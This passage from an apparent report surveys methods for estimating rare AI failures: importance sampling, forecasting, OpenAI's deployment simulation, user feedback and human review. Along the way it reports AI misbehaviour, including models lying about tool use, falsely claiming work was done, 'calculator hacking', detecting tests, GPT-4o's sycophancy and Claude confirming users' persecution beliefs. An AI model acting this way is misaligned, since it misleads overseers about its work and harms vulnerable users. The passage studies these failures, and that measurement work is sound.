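The zero in the second row comes from a sample of only 1,000 low-scoring outputs. By the rule of three, that result only rules out a failure rate above 0.3% among all low-scoring outputs, so they could contain up to about 2,970 more failures, nearly three times the estimate. If the reviewers had found one failure in that sample, it would have counted as 990 and almost doubled the total. Importance sampling saves work when most failures have high risk scores, but the company still has to read enough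 low-scoring outputs to confirm that they do.

Pinterest uses this method every day. Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight based on its number of views and its risk score. For outputs with one viewer, the number of views drops out and the weight becomes

w = s^γ + ε

where s is the risk score, γ controls how strongly the score affects selection, and ε is a small number that gives every output some chance. Without ε, an output with a score of zero could never enter the sample, and no reweighting could recover the failures among such outputs. In the team's simulations, values of γ between about 0.5 and 2 worked well, but precision fell sharply beyond that because a few outputs came to carry very large weights. If the risk score becomes less accurate over time, the estimate usually becomes less precise without becoming biased.

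The possible saving depends on how concentrated the failures are. Kim and colleagues tested three small language models on school arithmetic problems, using templates that each had about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. On a juggling problem, 82% of one model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7, and on a sugar-and-water problem, 86% of another model's errors occurred when the recipe called for one part water.

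The researchers' software started by drawing versions evenly, noted which values appeared in failures, and then drew those values more often. After several rounds, it used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate over all versions. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer model runs than even sampling. For another model, the reduction was 4-fold to 16-fold, depending on how many attempts the researchers combined into one answer by majority vote. The estimates also distinguished between models that ordinary tests could not tell apart. Two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on the same template had estimated failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

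Arithmetic templates suit this approach unusually well because the researchers could generate every version and knew every correct answer. Chatbot users write their own questions, so nobody has a full list to search. The software also needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out cases where failures were too rare to estimate. A company could instead use known patterns, such as a concentration of failures in personal topics, to decide which conversations to sample more heavily.

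### Forecasting failures that have not yet occurred

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a question that got a sound answer in testing may still have a small chance of producing a failure. Testers can estimate that chance by asking the question many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict failures among many more questions than they had tested.

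Their method uses the questions with the highest failure probabilities. As the number of questions grows, the highest probability tends to rise in a regular way. Suppose it is 0.1% among 100 questions and 1% among 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in questions multiplied this figure by two thirds. If the pattern continues, the figure will be about 3.1 for 10,000 questions and 2.0 for 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 5% and 13%. A company that saw nothing worse than 1% in its tests should then expect 100,000 questions to include one that fails about 13% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

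The researchers tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using models from Anthropic, where most of the team worked. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities was too low 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a system look safer than it is.

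These forecasts assume that the questions in testing and in real use come from the same distribution, which stops being true if attackers change their approach or a new feature attracts different users. The method also assumes that the ten highest probabilities follow the pattern that holds for rarer cases, and since it uses only ten, an unusual test set can make the forecast inaccurate. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because checking many complete answers would have taken too much computation. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

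*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure these small probabilities with less computation. It first shows that checking one answer per request can miss many failures. One small open model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

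Their method is a form of importance sampling. The researchers draw answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to produce it, relative to the altered one. If the altered version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. From 500 answers, they could estimate failure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling of that size would usually find no failures. In general, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, reports a similar reduction for one small model with a related method.

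The method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems. The altered model must be able to produce every kind of failure that the original can, or the estimate will miss some. A judge decides which answers are harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on small models that do not reason at length before answering, and only with single questions, not conversations.

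They also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. Even an exact failure probability for one wording can therefore poorly predict how often the model fails when thousands of users ask for the same thing in their own words.

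Both research teams used requests that they had written, generated or taken from test sets. They could estimate how likely a model was to fail on those requests, but not how often users would make them.

### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its large supply of real chatbot conversations to predict a model's failure rates before release. The company draws a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies, and the share that fail is the predicted failure rate. After release, the company can check the prediction by grading a sample of real replies in the same way.

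The study covered four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed by software. It tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concerned deceptive behaviour, such as inventing results from a tool or claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

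#### How accurate the forecasts were

The forecasts usually predicted the direction of large changes in the rate of prohibited content. The team compared nine categories across three releases, for 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused failures in the past, got seven right. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation got 20 right and the existing test got 16.

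The predicted rates were also often close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a failure occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger, as a selection of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 shows. The rates are failures per 100,000 replies.

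| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI would have come closer by assuming the rate would stay at 11.0.

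Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would be more accurate than reusing the previous model's rates. The forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate on average (p = 0.66). The error on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled out the large success on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

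The simulation did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of them, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was. Companies most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change. A company therefore has to consider all 20 forecasts, including those that wrongly predict a change.

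Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them in April after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 had been released by then, but they had not yet looked at the results. They later found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One affected the comparison with difficult prompts. The other affected the comparison with previous rates and was a copying error that gave the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. After the corrections, the simulation still beat the difficult prompts on average (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat this as a confirmed prediction because it made the corrections after seeing the results.

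#### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfectly realistic simulation would have produced the same failure rates as real use, but the rates often differed, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the mismatch came mainly from a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users. It has since fixed this difference, but the results for GPT-5.4 don't show how much the fix helped.

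Changes in what users ask mattered less in this study. Failure rates still varied from week to week, and for a typical category they varied more within one model's release period than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so user behaviour may not be the only cause. A company that measures its failure rate in one week should expect a different figure a month later, even if it keeps the same model.

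Tools are harder to simulate than conversation. An AI agent that edits files or sends messages could do real damage during a test, and the files may have changed since the original conversation. The team therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. A judge was then shown a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one. When the imitating model had little information, the judge chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

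Real conversations also have an advantage over artificial tests because models can often detect the tests and may respond to them differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all of the conventional tests as tests.

#### What the simulation leaves out

The sample included only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI employees, the coding product Codex, and other companies' products that use OpenAI's models. It also excluded conversations with attached files, so the main forecasts don't cover errors in summaries of uploaded documents. People who choose temporary chats may ask about more sensitive matters than other users, but this study can't show whether those chats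 fail more often.

The sample size limits how rare a failure the team can detect. To search for new kinds of failure in GPT-5.4, the team used about 700,000 real conversations from after the release. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appeared in that sample would have a rate below about 0.4 in 100,000. But the team assumed only that its automated search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and it allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raised the detection threshold to about 2.9 in 100,000. The search found no new kinds of failure above that rate. At 100 million replies a day, a failure just below the threshold would still occur nearly 2,900 times a day.

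The evidence that the search works is also limited. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour known from the period, and it was fairly common. For categories the team already tracks, OpenAI puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur in about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer dangers, it recommends other tests, such as having experts try to provoke them.

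All the failure rates depend on the model that graded the replies. OpenAI had checked its graders in earlier work, but it used the same grader for both the forecast and the real rate. If the grader missed half of harassment cases, both figures would be too low by the same factor and would still agree. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the simulation reproduced what the grader would find after release. To detect some deceptive behaviour, the grader also relied on signs of intent in the tested model's written reasoning, which may reveal less in future models.

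The grader assessed only one new reply in each conversation. Early experiments with several turns did not improve the forecasts, but a single reply can't show a companion chatbot isolating its user over several months.

### Testing with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' private conversations, but they can use public ones. The team tested this with WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who used ChatGPT for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have them published. For each of three GPT-5 models, the team replayed 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The replayed rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a given category, and was right 64%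 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that predictions from WildChat distinguished common failures from rare ones fairly well. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the models that wrote the original replies predated this behaviour. But 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a predicted rate of ten in 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about one to about 100 in 100,000.

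Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to tool use and longer tasks as in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outside auditor could use WildChat to compare ordinary chatbots, but it would be a poor basis for judging an AI agent that works through a long task.

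Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most, roughly tripling, for answers that concealed uncertainty, since a grader that sees only a confident answer may be unable to detect the model's uncertainty.

Even with perfect access and a perfect grader, sampling would measure how often the system fails but wouldn't show that a particular output is free of failures. Deployment simulation doesn't test any of the replies users see, because the model writes those after release.

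## What users report and what they miss

A random sample contains only a small share of a system's outputs, but users see almost all of them and could find failures that the sample leaves out. To report a failure to the company, a user has to notice it, regard it as a failure, find a way to report it, and think that reporting is worth the trouble. If half of the remaining users dropped out at each of these four steps, only one failure in 16 would be reported.

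A fault can be hard to notice when there is nothing to compare the answer with. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a database command meant to delete inactive accounts. Without the condition that limits it to inactive accounts, the command deletes every account, but it looks just as convincing to someone who can't read the database language. If a website published the faulty command, one of its readers would probably spot the error and leave a comment.

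Other users read the faulty sentence and see nothing wrong. Someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative may be glad to get a confident yes. A friend who read the same reply might object that the chatbot had heard only one side, but the friend never sees it. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which examines the feedback features of chatbots, argues that companies should discuss the purpose of these systems with the groups they affect, instead of fitting outputs to individual users' preferences. Such discussions would let other people object to how a chatbot generally behaves, though not to a particular reply they haven't seen.

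Users who notice a fault may not know where to report it. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page also describes a reporting tool inside the product and a separate web form for illegal content. A wrong answer about tax is usually not illegal, so a user who finds the form first might conclude that OpenAI doesn't want reports of such errors.

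Users also gain little from reporting a bad output, and they have no later viewers to protect. On Claude.ai, pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends the full text of the conversation to Anthropic, which may put off a user who has just described an illness. It is often easier to tell the chatbot it made a mistake and carry on.

### How often users rate chatbot answers

How often users rate AI outputs varies widely across published studies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 developers used an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a pilot of an assistant that helps doctors work with patients' records. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* covers rheumatology chatbots whose users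 were taking part in an evaluation.

| System | Answers or turns | Share rated | Share rated negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | about 36,000 | 0.6% | not given |
| Hospital records assistant | 815 | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Rheumatology chatbots | 6,291 | 42.5% | 3.0% |

Users of the rheumatology chatbots rated answers about seven times as often as the doctors in the hospital pilot, but almost all the additional ratings were positive. In both cases, about 3% of all answers got a negative rating. The hospital pilot had only 22 negative ratings, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows why a higher rating rate doesn't necessarily mean a company hears about more failures.

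End-of-conversation surveys have a similar problem. *Experience developing a pediatric medical chatbot in Singapore* reports that users completed the closing survey in 6% to 7% of sessions the chatbot handled alone, and in 17% to 21% of those that moved to live chat. Users were therefore less likely to give feedback when nobody else saw the answers.

None of these studies independently counted the bad answers, so they don't show what share of failures users report. A user who rates 5% of answers might rate nearly every obvious mistake and almost no subtle ones.

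Many complaints appear in the conversation rather than through the rating buttons. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each message that followed a reply from the assistant. It classified about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, which gave a signal more than 13 times as often as the rating buttons. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model agreed with them on 75% of messages overall and 85% of negative ones. This method can't detect anything in the third of conversations that ended after one question. It also measures only what the user thought of the reply, and the researchers point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one.

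Users may give overly generous ratings even when they have noticed a problem. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer asked people about their experience with chatbots. Their explicit ratings were much more lenient than their interview answers and correlated only weakly with them.

### Users who approve of risky conversations

The largest study of this problem is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Anthropic and two outside research groups. They searched a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for three forms of disempowerment, their term for ways a conversation could weaken a user's control over their own life. A conversation could distort the user's view of reality, lead them to hand over their moral judgements, or lead them to hand over personal decisions and actions.

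One model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, leaving 110,233 conversations. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment. In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

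Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the severe rate was about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows a higher figure for relationships, about 9.5%.

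#### Potential harm and observed harm

These figures measure the potential for harm, so a conversation can receive a severe grade even if the user ignored everything Claude wrote. The team separately looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user saying they had acted on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

| | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
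| Distorted view of reality | about 7,200 conversations | about 720 (0.048%) |
| Actions out of line with the user's values | about 13,200 conversations | about 270 (0.018%) |

The researchers found no signs of actual harm to users' moral judgements. They think their figures for observed harm are probably lower bounds, because a user who comes to regret something may never return to the conversation to mention it. But they did little testing of the model used to detect these signs. They adjusted its instructions until its answers matched theirs on a handful of examples, so its false alarm rate is also uncertain.

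#### What the ratings showed

Sharma and colleagues then applied the same grading to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. The paper charts these higher rates but doesn't give the percentages.

Ratings were well below the baseline when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often because these users had already expressed regret. Ratings were above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs. Most of these users continued to believe what they had been told, and someone who thinks a chatbot has helped them uncover a conspiracy has no reason to complain about it. A company that reviewed only conversations with a thumbs-down would therefore find these cases less often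 than one that read rated conversations at random.

Each rating covered a whole conversation, so the ratings don't prove that users liked the risky part. Users may have valued the sympathy or practical help that came with it. The researchers also couldn't test how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The pattern did hold within every subject area, so it isn't only a result of people rating personal conversations more highly than coding.

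#### How well the grading matched human labels

To validate the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of disempowerment and four risk factors such as emotional attachment. Claude Opus 4.5's grades matched 74.29% of the 350 labels exactly and were within one severity level for 96.29%.

The second figure is lenient because the scale has only four levels. A grader that answered "mild" every time would be within one level on every item except the severe ones. Random guessing would be within one level 62.5% of the time if all four grades were equally common. The measure also accepts "mild" in place of "moderate", although the boundary between them determines whether a conversation counts toward the 8% figure for relationships. Of the 350 grades, 260 were exactly right, 77 were off by one level and 13 were off by more.

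Fifty conversations are also too few to check a rate as low as 0.076%. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these false alarms would account for most of that figure. The rate could also be too low, because the first screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model considered moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture and shouldn't be taken as a precise measurement. The large difference between relationships and software is more reliable than either rate alone, unless the grader raises many more false alarms in personal conversations.

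### The GPT-4o update that users liked in trials

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then withdrew it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

User ratings had contributed to the problem during training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says they can favour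 more agreeable responses.

Ratings also failed to reveal the problem before release. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The trial users seemed to like it, and the company's automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured flattery. Some expert testers who talked with the model said it felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the positive results and these impressions, and it released the update.

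OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after watching early usage and user feedback, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, reproduced on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

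Public complaints about ChatGPT's flattery spread quickly. Many users posted screenshots of it, as DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes. A person who had enjoyed being called brilliant could then see that ChatGPT was praising other users in the same way, and people outside the conversation could object. This worked because the fault was common, easy to recognise and funny enough to post. Users are much less likely to publish a conversation about their marriage or their belief that someone is following them.

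OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery and would block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if trial users liked the model. It also planned to let some volunteers try new models early and comment on them. Unlike a thumbs-down, a written comment can explain why a response seems wrong.

### Failures that nobody had listed

Reviewers who check a random sample count failures under rules that the company has already written, so they may pass an output that breaks no rule. A user who complains may be objecting to something the rules don't cover. Sharma and colleagues had a model summarise conversations that users had rated, grouped the summaries, and used the groups along with their own reasoning to define the kinds of disempowerment they would measure. Positive ratings were useful too, because users approved of some of the most worrying conversations.

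Users can also supply information that a model doesn't find by itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected 1,000 cases from public conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. They had a model revise each answer twice, once with the user's objection and once without it. Another model assessed whether each revision had dealt with the objection.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
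| Resolved without the user's objection | 70% | 26% |
| Resolved with the user's objection | 89% | 53% |

When only the revision made with the user's objection fixed the problem, a judge that hadn't seen the objection chose that revision over the other version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A company that used this judge to decide whether user feedback was improving its answers would often have rejected the improvement.

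The exact percentages for these real conversations are uncertain, because a person who checked a sample of the model's decisions about whether an objection had been resolved showed only weak agreement with it (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, in a second experiment, where the researchers planted the errors and used a model to write the objections. In that experiment, feedback also raised the share of errors fixed, from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

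Some complaints reflect a user's preferences rather than a failure. A model classified only 48% of the complaints as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Others concerned one user's wishes, such as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such feedback as useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal. The noise is less of a problem when looking for new kinds of failure, because a person can read the complaints and discard the irrelevant ones before anyone changes the model.

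### Grouping reports to find a pattern

In the earlier example, 10,000 similar bad outputs produced about ten reports, at a rate of one report per 1,000 outputs. Chance would usually put the actual number between 4 and 17. That is enough to reveal a pattern if someone recognises that the reports concern the same fault. But the reports may reach different staff over several weeks, and each may look like an isolated mistake.

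Because every output is worded differently, software has to group the reports by what went wrong. Sharma and colleagues used a method for whole conversations that also suits reports:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of the relevant behaviour, such as "gives a dose for a child without asking the child's weight".
2. Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
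3. A program sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. In the k-means method, it starts with a centre for each group, assigns every description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.
4. A language model summarises each group, and people decide which groups describe a real failure.

The company should store the output, the preceding conversation and the model version with each report, because reviewers can't interpret a complaint such as "this is wrong" without that context. Reviewers also need to read some of the original reports in each group, if users have agreed to share them. Sharma and colleagues found that the summaries of their groups did not always match the underlying conversations.

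The number of groups affects what the company can find. If it sorts 5,000 reports into 100 groups, the average group contains 50, and ten reports about children's doses could go unnoticed in a larger group about medical advice. If it makes 5,000 groups, those ten reports may be scattered among several. It helps to try several numbers of groups and to search for the reports most similar to any that looks serious.

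Tracking the number of reports in each group over time can reveal a change in a small group. Suppose a company normally receives one report a week about children's doses and receives ten in the week after an update. If reports arrived independently at the usual rate, a week with ten or more would occur about once in nine million weeks. The company would still have to check whether something other than the update had prompted the reports, such as a news story about the problem or a more prominent report button.

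### Why reports can't give the failure rate

The number of reports depends on the number of failures and the chance that a user reports one. Ten reports could come from 10,000 failures if users report one in 1,000, or from 100 failures if they report one in ten. Knowing the total number of outputs doesn't help tell these cases apart.

Reports can even put failures in the wrong order, because users notice some kinds much more easily than others. The figures below are invented.

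| Failure | Failures in a week | Chance of a report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer stops halfway | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| The answer gives a wrong drug dose | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

A company that ranked its problems by number of reports would start with answers that stop halfway, even though wrong doses are ten times as common and more dangerous.

Ratings have the same weakness because users choose which conversations to rate. In the study of Claude, the screening model kept 21.6% of a sample of rated conversations for closer grading, but only 7.35% of ordinary ones. The researchers therefore warn against comparing rates in the two sets. They also found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not determine why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, or users may have become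 more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have made fewer coding mistakes for users to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings even if those conversations had not changed.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers of online services to publish regular reports on their content moderation, including notices and complaints from users, as OpenAI explains in the letter accompanying its 2025 report. A rise in notices and complaints could mean that a service has become worse or that its reporting form has become easier to find.

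A company can use reports to discover that wrong doses are a problem, then write a rule for them and count them in a random sample of medical answers. This takes much less work than correcting for unreported failures, which requires measuring how often users report the failures that reviewers find in a random sample. If users report one failure in 1,000, reviewers would have to find about 10,000 failures to see ten that users had also reported. By then, the sample alone would have given a precise failure rate.

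## Where human review still works

Somebody usually has to read a randomly sampled or user-reported output to decide whether it broke a rule. A large service can't do this for every output. At one minute each, reading 100 million outputs a day would take about 292,000 employees working eight hours a day, five days a week, and twice that if two people read each output. A team of 100 could read 48,000 outputs a day, or about one in 2,100. Its members are more useful where one decision affects many outputs, or where they have information that an automated checker lacks.

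### Testing a product before launch

In December 2025, the Washington Post launched Your Personal Podcast, which builds a short news programme for each listener in the paper's mobile app. A podcast advertising executive told Digiday that it was "customized for an audience of one". The podcast picks about four top stories based on what the listener has read and heard, and two AI hosts take turns summarising them, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. Listeners can also choose the topics, the hosts and a length of four to eight minutes.

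Bailey Kattleman, the Washington Post's head of product, explained in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (Chappell, 2025) that one language model turns an article into a short podcast script and another checks the script for accuracy before a synthetic voice reads it. The product team had also built an algorithm that scored the podcast on factual accuracy, attribution, tone of voice and how engaging it was.

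The Post's human testers found serious problems before the podcast launched. In three rounds of testing, they failed between 68% and 84% of the scripts, according to an internal review that Tani (2025) described in *'Iterate through'*. They graded each script as publishable or not, and were told to fail it "as a precaution" when in doubt, because the company wanted as complete a list of problems as possible. According to the review, further small changes to the prompts (the model's written instructions) would probably bring little improvement and could add risk. The product review team still recommended a release, and planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and label the podcast as a work in progress that could contain errors.

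*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that Post staff found mispronounced words, misattributed quotations and AI-invented quotations less than 48 hours after the podcasts launched. Some episodes also added commentary, for example by presenting a source's opinion as the Post's position. The Post's head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us".

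The Washington Post defended the podcast as still a beta, or trial version. According to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, a spokesperson said that digital products go through design, development and a beta, and that the Post launches them only if they succeed with customers. Before the release, the Post's chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, had told Morrissey in *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy* that for technology people "getting something slightly wrong is not the end of the world", while news organisations aim for perfection because print is permanent. He added that he could see both sides.

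A beta is a reasonable way to find out whether listeners like the hosts or the length. It is a weaker excuse for invented quotations, because the testers could have caught those without involving the public. This beta was open to every registered user of the app.

The testers' figures don't show how often the podcast invented quotations, because a script could also fail for something minor or doubtful. But even if the testers were overcautious in half of the failures, at least a third of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. A team can discover a problem this common by reviewing very few scripts. If 14 out of 20 randomly chosen scripts fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 46% to 88%. Listening to 20 six-minute episodes takes two hours.

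After the launch, editors had much less control. The Post's union pointed out to Chappell that the paper normally issues corrections for errors in its stories, and objected to holding the podcast to a lower standard. To correct a personal episode, an editor would have to find it among all the others and then reach the one person who had already heard it.

The podcast seems to have survived at least until the following spring. In February 2026, the Post cut about a third of its staff and closed Post Reports, a conventional podcast, according to Bloomberg Government's *Washington Post Cuts to Eliminate Sports, Book Sections* (2026). But the introduction to MIT Sloan Management Review's interview with Khosla, *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (5 May 2026), described the paper's experiments with personalised AI podcasts as continuing. McQuarrie's *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger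 Audiences* (2026) still described the product as available in June, but relied partly on coverage of the launch. Museum of Failure's *Washington Post AI podcasts* says that restructuring under the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, ended the podcast, but gives no date or source. None of these accounts shows whether the error rate improved.

### Approving the parts instead of each output

Editors could have checked the podcast after launch if its episodes had been made of reusable parts. If the Post offered 100 stories a day, each in five versions for different pairs of hosts, editors would have 500 scripts of up to two minutes to check. That is at most about 17 hours of listening, which two editors could finish in a day. If the AI instead wrote a new six-minute episode for each of 100,000 listeners, checking them would take 10,000 hours. Software could still personalize the podcast by choosing and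 ordering the approved scripts for each listener.

Templates extend this idea to text that varies more. A game might generate quests from the sentence "Bring [number] [item] to [character]", with 40 items, 30 characters and any number from three to ten. This gives 9,600 quests, but a reviewer only has to approve one sentence, 70 names and a range of numbers. A program can then check every combination for faults such as an item that players can't obtain until after they meet the character. Some combinations may still be bad even though each part is fine, such as a quest to bring ten wedding rings to a grieving widow, so reviewers also need to read a sample of finished quests.

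Reviewers need to approve the source material and also restrict what the model may do with it. Kattleman told Chappell that everything in the podcast was based on Washington Post journalism, which the paper's editors had presumably already checked, but the AI still invented quotations. For example, a program could copy each quotation and its speaker's name directly from the article, and block any other text in quotation marks. This would prevent most invented quotations, but the hosts could still misrepresent someone's views in their own words.

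### Mapping what a game generator can produce

Many game generators have too many possible outputs for anyone to check them all, but reviewers can look at the overall range of outputs instead. Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead introduced expressive range analysis for this purpose in 2010. As *Tension Space Analysis for Emergent Narrative* (2020) describes it, developers choose some measurements, generate many examples, measure each one and plot the results as a heatmap.

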